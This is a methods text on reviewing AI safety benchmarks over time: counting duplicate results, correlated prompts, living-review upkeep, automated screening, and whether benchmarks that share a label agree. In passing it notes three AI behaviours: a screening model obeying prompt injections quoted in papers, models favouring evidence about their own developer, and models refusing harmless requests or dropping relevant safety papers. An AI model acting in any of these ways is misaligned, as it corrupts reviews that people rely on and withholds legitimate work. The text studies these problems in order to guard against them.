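When a leaderboard copies a developer's score, the review should count that score once. If someone runs the model on the benchmark again, the score is a new result, even if the model and benchmark have the same names. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The difference came from the testing software, so a reviewer should keep both scores and record which software produced each.

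Reports can change after publication, too. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows that the company changed a score from 70.7% to 70.6% within days of release. The company also changed the benchmark name "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" throughout. Anyone who extracted results from the first copy would have recorded the wrong benchmark name, so the form needs to include the date of the copy used.

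Model names cause a similar problem. The database that Batzner and colleagues built lists 610 runs for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The combined 1,214 runs would make it the second most tested model in the database, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211. But merging the entries could mix results from two different models, because Anthropic gave the same name to the original model and to the upgraded version that NIST used in its hijacking tests.

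### Results that share prompts

Separate results may depend on each other. *AlphaAlign* (2025) applied two jailbreak methods to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and used the output as two new benchmarks. A model tested on all three gets three scores, but they come from the same requests. If AdvBench omits some kind of harm, so do the two new benchmarks.

The more strongly the errors in the results are correlated, the less information each additional result adds. If n results are equally precise and each pair has correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. At a correlation of 0.8, three results are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones. The correlation between results from AdvBench and its offshoots may be lower, since a jailbreak changes how models respond, but a reviewer who assumes it is zero will be too confident.

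Scores depend on each other even more directly when they come from the same outputs, as NESSiE's three scores do. *Safety for Whom?* used one automated judge to measure unsafe content and another to measure refusals in the same responses to three benchmarks, so it got six scores from three sets of responses.

Prompts within a benchmark can overlap as well. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that 16% of the items in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, were near-duplicates, compared with 3.5% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. There is no agreed threshold for calling two prompts duplicates, so the exact share is debatable. But a margin of error calculated as if every HarmBench item were independent is probably too narrow.

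Shared prompts are useful for some purposes. Maple and colleagues could attribute the rise in unsafe responses to the jailbreaks because the underlying requests stayed the same. Two models are also easier to compare when tested on identical prompts. Shared prompts become a problem when a reviewer counts scores from them as separate confirmations of one conclusion.

Reviewers who run the models themselves can remove the overlap between benchmarks. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled prompts from seven public datasets, including HarmBench, and used automated text comparison to remove near-duplicates. About 43,000 prompts remained after this and other filtering. Reviewers who have access only to published totals can't subtract the repeated prompts, but they can record where each benchmark's prompts came from and mark related results as a group.

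A shared topic is weaker evidence of overlap. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five benchmarks by meaning and found similar themes with different emphases. The median prompt length was between 55 and 136 characters in three benchmarks and over 700 in the other two, so these datasets are very unlikely to be copies of one another.

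### Two public stores of results

Reviewers can now save time by starting with Every Eval Ever instead of extracting every detail by hand. By May 2026, it contained more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record has five blocks: who produced the result, which model they tested, the settings they used, the scores and what they mean (including whether higher is better), and optionally the individual prompts and outputs.

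Batzner and colleagues require only a few fields, so that incomplete reports can enter the database. Their software flags likely duplicates but keeps them, and maintainers add corrections as new records without overwriting old ones. This suits a living review because readers can trace what changed, but reviewers have to remove the duplicates themselves.

A second project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), uses these records as input and places each score on a path with five levels. The table shows two of its examples, both from tests of ability. GPT-5 scored 99.4% in mathematics, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 84.3% on graduate-level science questions.

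| Level | Meaning | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics | None |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy | Accuracy |

The Kimi score began as a record from Writer, an AI company with no stated link to Moonshot. The record lists the testing software and its version, the copy of the dataset and the date of the run. Evaluation Cards then standardises the names, keeps the original spellings and attaches a description of the benchmark. That description covers a set of 448 questions, but the Diamond subset has 198, and the score exactly matches 167 correct answers out of 198. A reviewer who took the number of items from the attached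 description would more than double the sample size.

The path doesn't fully identify a result either. Elsewhere in the same paper, Reuel and colleagues report that Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5 a score of 98.9% on MATH-500. Different GPT-5 settings could explain the discrepancy. The five levels describe only the test, so reviewers also need the model's set-up.

Automated matching also needs checking. In samples of 200 names of each kind, the project's software handled 98.3% of model names correctly, but only 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. The names came from the data used to develop the software, so it may do worse on new ones.

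The largest gap is in the settings. Reuel and colleagues sorted their data into 50,461 groups, each with one model, one benchmark and one metric path. Of these groups, 96.5% lacked at least one field from the minimal set needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, that set has only two fields, temperature (which controls randomness) and maximum output length. For agents, it also includes the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no agent result had either. Developers' own reports were less complete than outside ones.

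A reviewer might find some of the missing settings in the original papers, since a program that copies a results table won't necessarily pick up details from an appendix. The 96.5% therefore measures only what a reviewer can get from the database. But the minimal set is too small for safety results, because a record could include both settings and still leave out the safeguards, the judge and the number of attempts.

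Every Eval Ever has other limits for this purpose. None of its 25 most frequently recorded benchmarks appears to be a dedicated safety benchmark. In EvalEval's *Review summary* of comments on the database's format, a reviewer asks about systems that combine several models, and the reply postpones support for them. An email agent that uses a separate model to screen incoming messages would be such a system.

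### A minimum extraction form

Reviewers therefore need their own form. Much of it can come from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of items, the grading method, the number of runs and the uncertainty. A safety synthesis also needs to record how repeated attempts were counted and where the prompts came from.

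Leaving out even one field can make a score unusable. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project despite its name, includes a completed reporting card for the open model OLMo 2. The card lists a safety score of 80.6 without stating the metric, so a reader can't tell what the number measures.

The form below contains the Llama 2 result from the repetition experiment.

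| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| Safeguards | The model's own safety training |
| Benchmark | 160 prompts published by Chu and colleagues |
| Related results | Chu and colleagues' tests of 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with prompts from the same study |
| Intended inputs | Requests that break AI providers' usage policies |
| Conditions | Unmodified prompts, single exchanges, temperature 2.0 |
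| Attempts and counting rule | 50 responses per prompt; one success is enough |
| Behaviour | Complying with the request |
| Judge | Different from the judge in the original study |
| Comparator | Best jailbreak in the original study, 88% |
| Score | 83%; lower is safer |
| Sampling uncertainty | About 6 points either way, if the 160 prompts are independent |
| Who ran the test | Microsoft researchers (third party) |
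| Source | Chouldechova and colleagues, 2026 |

Some of the intended inputs are harmless. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it is not a safety failure.

The email company could exclude this result quickly, since the requests come from the user and the model has no mailbox. The 0.5% figure for Opus 4.8 with safeguards is closer to what the company needs, although it comes from a browser agent and counts single attempts. If attackers don't learn from failed attempts, a 0.5% rate per attempt could mean anywhere from 0.5% to about 5% over ten attempts, depending on how the risk is spread across scenarios. The company's limit is 1%, so this result can't answer its question either.

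## Keeping a review current

The closest published result was not enough to answer the email company's question, but a better one might appear next month, and Anthropic may have replaced the model by then. Reviewers who want to keep up with such changes need rules for when to search, what counts as news and when to stop.

### What living mode means

Cochrane (2019) defines a living systematic review as one that is "continually updated, incorporating relevant new evidence as it becomes available". The team searches the main databases every month, adds important evidence according to rules it published beforehand, and tells readers how current the review is. It selects, appraises and combines studies as in any other systematic review. Only the maintenance differs, so a team can convert an existing review to a living one and later convert it back.

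Several other products also promise recent evidence:

| Product | How new evidence gets in | What readers can tell about its currency |
|---|---|---|
| Living review | Searches at a stated interval, with published rules for updating | Date of the last search, and any studies found but not yet included |
| Updated review | A new edition when the team thinks it worthwhile | Date of the search behind the latest edition |
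| Rapid review | One quick search, often with shortened methods | Date of that search |
| Live leaderboard | The operators add scores as they run or receive them | Often only the date of the latest entry |

Garner and colleagues define an update as a new edition of a published review with new data, methods or analyses. Even a review with frequent new editions isn't living unless the team has committed to a search schedule.

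A leaderboard can be more current than any review because a new score can be posted within hours of a test. But its operators normally show only results from their own tests or results that others submit. They don't search for conflicting results elsewhere, appraise them or grade a conclusion, so a leaderboard is only one of several sources for a living review.

### When it is worth the trouble

Under Cochrane's 2019 guidance, a review should meet three conditions for living mode. The question must be a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence must be uncertain, and new evidence must be likely to change the conclusion. Lasserson presented the same conditions in May 2026 in *Cochrane's work on living evidence synthesis*.

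A field can produce many new studies without meeting the last condition. One team reviewing diagnostic tests for COVID-19 retired its review because new studies kept repeating the weaknesses of the old ones. Similarly, the email company would learn nothing about planted instructions from another ten refusal scores on familiar harmful requests.

Many living reviews don't show that they meet the conditions. *Compliance with existing standards* (Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 23 Cochrane living reviews clearly met all three, and none of 23 randomly chosen living reviews from elsewhere did. The assessment relied on what the reviewers had stated explicitly, so some reviews may have met the conditions without saying so. In a small sample of newer reviews, four of five from Cochrane and one of five from elsewhere met them.

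The email company's question qualifies for a living review because the company has a purchase to decide on, the available rates don't match its situation, and developers publish new prompt injection results when they release new models. An ordinary review would be enough for the question of whether the original Llama 2 refused too many harmless questions, since the answer is fairly clear and few buyers still need it.

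AI safety benchmarks as a whole would be too broad a subject to update monthly. Siafis, McCutcheon and colleagues (2023) planned to start their living review of a new type of drug, *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, with narrow inclusion criteria and broaden them in later versions. A benchmark team could likewise begin with prompt injection against agents that use tools, and add other kinds of test once the update routine works.

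### A month in a living review

Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, describe how they kept a Cochrane review current through 30 monthly searches and three full updates. Its subject is whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. Their work followed Cochrane's general scheme:

1. Before the living phase began, they had an up-to-date ordinary review in place and published the rules for maintaining it.
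2. On the first working day of each month, they ran automated searches of the main databases. Cochrane allows teams to check slower sources, such as conference proceedings, every three or six months.
3. Within a week, two people separately screened the titles, abstracts and full texts.
4. They extracted data from every new study and assessed its risk of bias, whether or not an update was due.
5. They decided whether the evidence found since the last version would change the conclusions.
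6. They told readers what they had found. If they had triggered an update, they aimed to publish it within three months of the search.

Step 5 is the hardest. Cochrane notes that nobody has established how large a numerical change should trigger an update. Butler and colleagues set three triggers: a change in what an outcome means for readers, a change in the certainty of the evidence, or a study of something new, such as the first trial in pregnant women. If they couldn't tell how a new study would affect the results, they could add it to the analysis and check, although repeating the analysis increases the risk of false positives.

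Garner and colleagues doubt that mechanical rules can work, partly because a study can be too important to omit even if it doesn't change the review's conclusions. They cite a deworming trial of two million children, which confirmed what a Cochrane review had already concluded, but readers would have distrusted the review without it. Teams that expect a steady stream of studies can update at fixed intervals instead of deciding each month whether to update. Cochrane updated the busiest of its pilot reviews every four months.

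New studies also appear while an update is in production. Butler and colleagues would interrupt an update only for evidence that changed the certainty or direction of the main result or revealed a serious new harm, and would leave everything else for the next version. Without such a rule, a team in a fast-moving field might never publish.

Between versions, readers depend on a status notice. Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, recommend that it state whether the review is ongoing or retired, when the team last searched, which eligible studies it has found since the latest version, and when the next version is due. A notice for the email company's question might read like this, with invented findings:

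> This review is ongoing. We last searched on 1 December 2026 and found two new results for Claude Opus 4.8. They do not change the conclusion, and we will add them in version 4, due in February 2027. Anthropic has since released a newer model. We have found no eligible results for it, so the conclusion does not cover it.

Cochrane requires teams to move old notices to a history section instead of overwriting them. Akl and colleagues also want each version to list changes to the methods, results and authors since the previous one. If the methods changed, the team should state whether it applied the new ones to studies already in the review. Akl and colleagues looked for a published example of such a statement and found none.

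A living review's conclusions can change without any new evidence. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes a living review of psoriasis drugs whose team switched to a revised tool for judging bias. The switch changed the bias rating of 45% of the trials for one measure of skin improvement and 60% of those for serious side effects. Without a note about the new tool, readers could mistake such changes for new evidence about the drugs.

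Cochrane advises teams to consider each year whether a review should stay living, and to end living mode when the review no longer meets all three conditions or the resources run out. A team that ends it should publish a final update and explain why it stopped. Butler and colleagues cite a review of delayed antibiotic prescriptions that was living from 2017 until 2022, when its authors judged the evidence certain enough to stop.

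Retired reviews sometimes need reopening. Garner and colleagues recall that the evidence for giving steroids to women in premature labour seemed settled. Then a large trial published in 2015 found that promoting the treatment in low- and middle-income countries increased deaths among newborns.

### What happened to the COVID-19 reviews

The COVID-19 pandemic has been the largest test of living reviews so far. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, found 25 such reviews. By June 2023, the review teams had never updated 13 of them, and had updated eight once and four more than once.

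To see how current the reviews were, De Silva and colleagues compared the 16 on treatment or prevention that were still in living mode with a list of trials kept for Australia's treatment guidelines. Of 241 relevant trials, the review teams had assessed 118 and listed four as awaiting assessment. Of the 119 missing trials, 69 came out after the latest version of the review, but 49 appeared while a finished version was waiting for publication, so some reviews were already out of date when they were published.

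The median time from search to publication was 152 days. Of 19 versions submitted before October 2021, 18 came out within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later did. De Silva and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial work. For six reviews, updates had been promised every four to six months, but only one was updated on schedule.

A review can miss a trial and still reach the right conclusion. The review authors believed that their conclusions still held, and De Silva and colleagues did not redo the analyses, so their study can't show otherwise. But readers had little way to check, because only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode used a public spreadsheet to report studies found after publication, and the others didn't report them at all. De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews.

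They also interviewed six authors who had worked on 14 of the reviews. The six described editorial delays, funding that ended, piles of weak studies to screen, and colleagues who returned to their normal jobs as the emergency faded. One concluded that a living review was "just a review that's updated here and there". Six people are a small sample and the pandemic was an unusual time, but Natarajan and colleagues cite a survey of 76 living reviews that found similar lapses. Among those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none of the 76 had published a notice of retirement.

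Other teams kept updating their reviews. The Pan American Health Organization updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times, expanding it from 44 studies to 924 trials. Butler and colleagues had funding from a charity, a core team of three who met every week, and a process agreed with their editors. Those are plausible reasons for their success, though we can't tell from one team's account of its own work which mattered most.

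Butler and colleagues call the time commitment high but don't say how many hours it takes. Estimates from Cochrane's pilot reviews vary widely. Search specialists needed 30 minutes to six hours for each monthly search. According to Natarajan and colleagues, authors spent five minutes to 32 hours a month, and teams had three to 300 records to screen. A new team would learn more about its workload from running its own search for a few months than from any average.

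### Where benchmark results appear

Living reviews in medicine get most of their evidence from medical databases, but benchmark results are more scattered. Developers usually publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, on their own websites. The proposed schedule below adapts Cochrane's schedule to these sources. A team should revise it after seeing what each source contributes.

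| Source | When to check | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints and conference papers | Monthly, by automated search | Query, date and number of records |
| System cards | On release and again at the next monthly search | A dated copy and any changelog |
| Leaderboards and results databases | Monthly | A dated export and the version of the test |
| Reports by governments and other outside testers | Monthly | A dated copy |
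| Reference lists and calls for suggestions | Every three to six months | How the team found each item |

Reviewers need to check system cards a second time because developers can correct them, as Anthropic did with the Opus 4.6 card within days of release. They also need to save dated exports of leaderboards because the operators can overwrite a score or close the site. Medical reviewers had the same problem in 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discontinued its database of COVID-19 articles.

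Searching in several ways also helps. Natarajan and colleagues describe three groups that searched separately for trials of long COVID treatments. Only about a quarter of the trials in the combined collection turned up in all three searches. Preprints on prompt injection may be easier to find, but a team that relies on one query cannot tell what it misses.

### New models and old results

Monthly searches can still be too slow when a company is about to switch models. Kim, Oda and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*, plan to search every six months, with extra updates when regulators approve a drug or researchers publish a pivotal trial. For benchmarks, the nearest equivalent to an approval is the release of a model that the review's readers could adopt. A change in safeguards should also prompt an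 update, since safeguards made a large difference in the browser tests of Opus 4.8.

The release of a new model should trigger a search and a new status notice. If the search finds nothing to add, the review doesn't need a new version, but the notice should make clear that the existing conclusion doesn't extend to the new model.

Old scores can't replace missing scores for a newer model, because an injection rate for Opus 4.6 doesn't estimate the rate for Opus 4.8. Cochrane asks teams to decide in the protocol how to handle "legacy" evidence, such as trials of a drug that has lost its licence. A benchmark team could keep old results, labelled with the exact model version and date, and exclude them from estimates for later versions.

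The old results still show how much scores have changed between earlier versions, and so how risky it would be to guess the next version's scores. They are also useful to anyone who still runs an older open model.

Each new AI model brings back much of the uncertainty, whereas evidence about a drug can build up until a review no longer needs updating. Reviewers of benchmarks therefore need separate rules for closing the entry on one model and ending the whole review. They can close an entry when the provider withdraws the model, and end the review when its question no longer matters to anyone or several searches in a row find nothing. Kim and colleagues plan to retire their review after two consecutive searches without a new study, which would take a year on their schedule, but two would be far too few if the searches were monthly.

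Publication also has to be faster. The median delay for the COVID-19 reviews was 152 days, which could use up much of the time before a developer replaces a model. Kim and colleagues will put each numbered version in an online repository and consider a journal article mainly when the conclusions change or a new drug is approved. That arrangement would suit benchmarks better than waiting for a journal each time. Other fields have the same problem, and Lasserson also asked whether publishing is compatible with accumulating evidence.

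### Retiring a benchmark

Some benchmarks become saturated while the review is still in use. A benchmark is saturated when almost every model gets the best possible score, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. If the attempts were independent, this result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Two models with perfect scores on this test could therefore be on opposite sides of the email company's 1% limit.

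A reasonable rule would be to stop ranking models on a benchmark once the differences between the leading ones have stayed within sampling error for two updates. Testers should still keep running the benchmark if it is cheap to run, because a future model could fail a safety test that every current model passes.

A benchmark has leaked if its items have entered training data, so a model may score well because it has seen the test. Results from models trained before the leak remain usable. Often only the developer knows what the training data contained, in which case it is more honest to put a warning beside the score than to delete it.

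Developers can train models to resist published attacks, so a low success rate on an old attack collection may show only that the developer has addressed those attacks. NIST's hijacking tests showed how much new attacks can change the result. The review should give the dates of both the attacks and the test.

A team should publish its rules for updating the review before the scores are available. Otherwise it could drop a benchmark because a favoured model did badly on it, and readers couldn't tell.

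### Letting software screen and extract

Automation could remove much of the routine work, so its error rates matter. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026) covers 24 studies, found in searches up to April 2025, that used or developed AI or semi-automated tools for living reviews. In nine of them, mean recall, the share of relevant items the tool found, was 96%. Precision, the share of the tool's selections that were relevant, ranged from 0.2% to 100%.

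At 96% recall, a review with 80 eligible papers, the number kept by an earlier search for agent security benchmarks, would miss about three. At the worst precision, people would have to read 500 selected records for each relevant one. The 96% figure is rough because it averages very different tools and uses the midpoint whenever a study reported a range.

*Mapping the Influence of Infant–Parent Relational Quality on Life Course Relationships* used an automated screening tool, LitQuest, to exclude 12,090 of 15,454 records, which left 3,364 for people to screen. The search and screening together missed at least nine eligible articles, which the reviewers later found by following citations.

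Natarajan and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, screened titles and abstracts. It kept every study that the human reviewers eventually included, and between 58% and 100% of those they let through after reading only the abstract. The lower figure is less worrying than it looks, because reviewers let through many studies at this stage that they reject after reading the full paper.

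Errors in extraction are harder to notice. In another test that Natarajan and colleagues describe, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus separately extracted the same data. They agreed on 87% of the items, and 94% of the agreed answers were correct. Where they disagreed, accuracy was about 40–50%, rising to 76% after each model criticised the other's answer. If people had checked only the disagreements, they would have missed errors in about 5% of all items. In a benchmark review, such an error could swap the rates with and without safeguards.

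Both tests used models that are now old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the published figures come mostly from health research, and a results table in a system card may list dozens of combinations of model, safeguard and number of attempts. A team should therefore measure its own tool on a sample that people have already coded, and repeat the check whenever the tool's model changes. People should also read a random sample of the records the tool rejects, and they should do the extraction themselves for any number that a conclusion depends on.

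Safety papers create two unusual risks for these tools. Papers on prompt injection often quote the attacks, and a language model that reads them could follow the quoted instructions. A model might also refuse to process a paper full of harmful requests. If the software treats the refusal as "not relevant", the review loses the kind of study it is meant to include. The team should log refusals as errors and send those papers to a person.

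Akl and colleagues left AI out of their standard because its use isn't specific to living reviews. Under the general PRISMA standard, however, a review should give details of any automation tools used in screening, extraction and bias assessment. For a language model, those details should include the exact version, the prompt and the date.

### A model in its own review

The email company might use Claude to collect evidence about Claude. Any systematic error in the model's favour, such as rejecting unfavourable papers more often or treating unclear results more leniently, would then affect the conclusion. Researchers have studied whether AI judges favour their own outputs. The error rates above don't show whether something similar happens in screening or extraction, because they don't separate evidence about the tool's own developer from other evidence.

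Average recall can hide a bias against unfavourable papers. If a review has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable papers, a tool that misses 1% of the favourable ones and 7% of the unfavourable ones would still have a recall of 96%, the same as the mean across the nine studies.

Using a competitor's model might only reverse the bias. Two models from different developers make a better check, though they can share mistakes. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, for example, gave some of the same wrong answers. The team could also replace model names with codes before extraction, but a distinctive score or product description may still identify the model. The most direct test is to compare the tool's errors on papers about its own developer's models with its errors on papers about other developers' models. Until someone has done that for a given tool, people should make the final decisions on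 evidence about that tool's developer.

Reviewers need to do more than glance at the tool's answer, because they may accept it too readily. For the most important results, they should extract the number themselves before seeing the tool's answer.

### People, money and independence

Cochrane advises a team to have a coordinator, a search specialist and at least two people who can screen every month. A team reviewing benchmarks also needs someone who can run the tests, to check doubtful scores and fill gaps. If two people independently screen 300 records a month at a minute per record, they spend ten hours between them. Extraction could easily take longer, because one system card may contain dozens of results.

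A living review needs funding for as long as it promises readers updates. Cancer Research UK, a charity, paid for the e-cigarette review, and the review team considered the review's future 18 months into the living phase, while there was still time to look for more funding. Several COVID-19 review teams lost their funding and continued with their institutions' own money, which meant the reviews had to compete with other research. A budget should therefore reserve enough for a final version and a retirement notice.

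AI developers can provide money, free access and technical help, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable conclusion. A review team could let a developer correct factual errors without giving it any say over which results to include, and could publish the developer's comments. The team should also disclose any free use of a paid model, since that is a form of support.

Reviewers' competing interests can change during a living review, for instance when a reviewer takes a job at an AI company. Akl and colleagues ask reviewers to report funding, competing interests and each author's role separately for every version. A reviewer who joins a developer should at least stop judging results about that company's models and those of its direct competitors.

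De Silva and colleagues faced a similar conflict of interest in their study of the COVID-19 reviews. Two of them, Turner and McDonald, disclosed that they had helped write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews. De Silva, a medical student who had not been involved in such reviews before, extracted the data on how the reviews had fared.

Cochrane suggests asking authors at the start whether they would hand the review to another team if they could no longer maintain it. A handover is practical only if the new team also gets the search log, the extraction forms and the saved copies of system cards, since the original web pages for the cards may have changed by then.

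## Whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing

Suppose the email company finds two benchmarks labeled as tests of resistance to prompt injection. A model resists 90% of the attacks on one and 50% on the other, for an average of 70%. That average is useful only if both benchmarks measure the same thing, each with some error. If one uses crude commands on web pages and the other uses well-disguised requests in calendar entries, the average doesn't describe the model's resistance to either kind of attack.

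### Two checks from psychology

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists have long checked it by correlating test scores. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with those of an established test of the same or a similar concept, and discriminant validity if they correlate less strongly with scores on tests of different concepts. For example, a new refusal benchmark should rank models much as other refusal benchmarks do, and not simply reproduce the models' ranking on mathematics benchmarks.

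The Spearman correlation is the usual measure of how closely two rankings agree. It is +1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Few if any safety benchmarks have been validated well enough to serve as a standard for judging others, so Desai and colleagues compare each benchmark with all the others that share its label. This avoids relying on a single benchmark that may be invalid, but if most benchmarks with a label are flawed in the same way, their results will still agree.

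### The argument against averaging by label

The argument has three premises:

1. An average of several results estimates a quantity only if all of them estimate that quantity.
2. Benchmarks that measure the same quantity should rank the same models in roughly the same order.
3. Many safety benchmarks with the same label do not.

If all three are true, a shared label isn't a good enough reason to average two scores.

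Two benchmarks that measure the same quantity can still correlate weakly, because noise in their scores lowers the correlation. If 70% of the variation in each benchmark's scores reflects real differences between models, the two will correlate at only about 0.7. If the share is 30%, they will correlate at about 0.3. This share is low when a benchmark has few items or when the models are nearly equally safe. A weak correlation is therefore evidence that two benchmarks measure different quantities only when the scores on both mostly reflect real differences between models.

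Agreement on rankings doesn't prove that the scores are interchangeable either. On XSTest, the three judges ranked the models identically but disagreed by more than 20 percentage points about how often Llama 2 refused.

One reply to the argument is that some safety concepts combine parts that need not correlate. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health. The score can be valid even if a baby's skin colour doesn't predict its reflexes. Similarly, an email agent should resist planted instructions, decline to write scams and keep customer data private, and a model can be good at one of these and bad at another.

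The reply is a good defence of the individual benchmarks but a weaker one of averaging them. The Apgar score has a fixed list of parts and a fixed rule for adding them up. An average over whatever "safety" benchmarks a reviewer finds has neither, so its weights depend on which tests researchers chose to build. If there were ten refusal benchmarks and one privacy benchmark, refusal would count ten times as much as privacy.

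An average can also hide important differences between models. A model that refuses every request scores 100% on refusing harmful requests and 0% on answering harmless ones. A model that refuses nothing gets the opposite scores, so both average 50%. If a review needs an overall safety score, the reviewers have to choose and justify its components and their weights, and they should still report each component separately.

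### What 56 benchmarks showed

The best evidence for the third premise comes from Desai and colleagues, who ran 17 ability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks on models from 31 families. They labeled each benchmark by what its creators said it measured, giving similar descriptions the same label. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model scored barely higher than the median model, and four whose rankings depended on the exact format of the answer, which left 48.

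Benchmarks of the same ability agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks within each category varied widely and were often near zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison with individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which items a model would pass, first from one underlying score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, separate scores should hardly help. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, separate scores improved accuracy by 0.012 for pairs with the same ability label and by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. So benchmarks with the same safety label have less in common than those with the same ability label, but the difference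 in this test is modest.

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from how they were grouped. For example, the label "safety detection" covers one benchmark meant to measure "safety discrimination capabilities" and another that its creators call a content safety dataset. A reviewer who used narrower labels might find better agreement. Desai and colleagues don't treat weak correlations as proof that the benchmarks are poorly constructed, since the concepts they measure may have several dimensions.

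#### The scoring format

A benchmark's format can affect rankings more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues found that the gender and race sections of one benchmark agreed better than two tests of gender bias did. If bias benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as separate traits, the two gender tests should have agreed better.

They also compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free text scored by exact match, and free text scored by an AI judge. In a regression that included both format and concept, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether an AI judge was used, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark clustered with other multiple-choice tests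 rather than with the free-text refusal benchmarks.

That second division may overstate the effect of format. AI judges suit free-text refusals and are less necessary for reasoning questions with one right answer, so dividing benchmarks by whether they use an AI judge may partly separate those that measure refusal from those that don't. The bias comparison and the multiple-choice refusal test don't have this problem, and they also suggest that format has an effect.

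#### Refusal and over-refusal

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In the item-level test, scoring these two kinds of refusal separately helped more than using separate scores for any other combination, with a gain of 0.062. Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of benchmark measure different concepts, as their creators intended.

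The two benchmarks may instead measure a single trait, such as a general readiness to refuse, which would produce a strong negative correlation between their scores. The shared-score model would still fail, because it can't represent benchmarks that run in opposite directions. Under either interpretation, reviewers shouldn't average the scores, because more of the trait is good on one benchmark and bad on the other.

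#### Bias scores that follow ability

BBQ, a bias test that developers often report, includes questions about ambiguous situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. This may explain why BBQ accuracy follows reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. The difference in correlation averaged 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

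Desai and colleagues found a similar problem in the fairness part of DecodingTrust, a larger test suite. The model reads a description of a person and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and it loses points if its predictions differ by race or gender. A model that knows more about real income gaps may therefore score worse. Scores on this benchmark correlated negatively with knowledge tests, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias tests.

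Not every benchmark failed the check. OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, fitted its own label far better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

The main findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024. But Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks. They also tested only single exchanges in text, so the results don't show whether benchmarks for agents agree.

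### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent benchmarks and used 12 models and four benchmarks to try to determine whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. The pressure on the agent comes from the user in AgentHarm, from planted instructions in InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and from a performance target in ODCV-Bench.

Overall agreement among the benchmarks, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). To calculate W, you rank the models on each benchmark and add up each model's ranks. W is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models the same way, which puts the totals as far apart as they can be, and 0 if every model has the same total.

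The value of W expected by chance is 1 divided by the number of rankings, which is 1/4 here. This is because, for four rankings without ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of benchmarks is (4W − 1)/3, which is zero when W is 1/4. At W = 0.10 the average correlation is −0.2, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than random rankings would on average. The p-value means that about 94% of sets of random rankings would agree at least as well.

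Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks appear to measure independent dimensions of safety, but a non-significant result doesn't establish independence. One model had no AgentHarm score, so Kendall's W covers only 11 models. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.28. The test would usually miss a weaker relationship. An average can also hide a positive correlation between one pair of benchmarks and a negative correlation between another.

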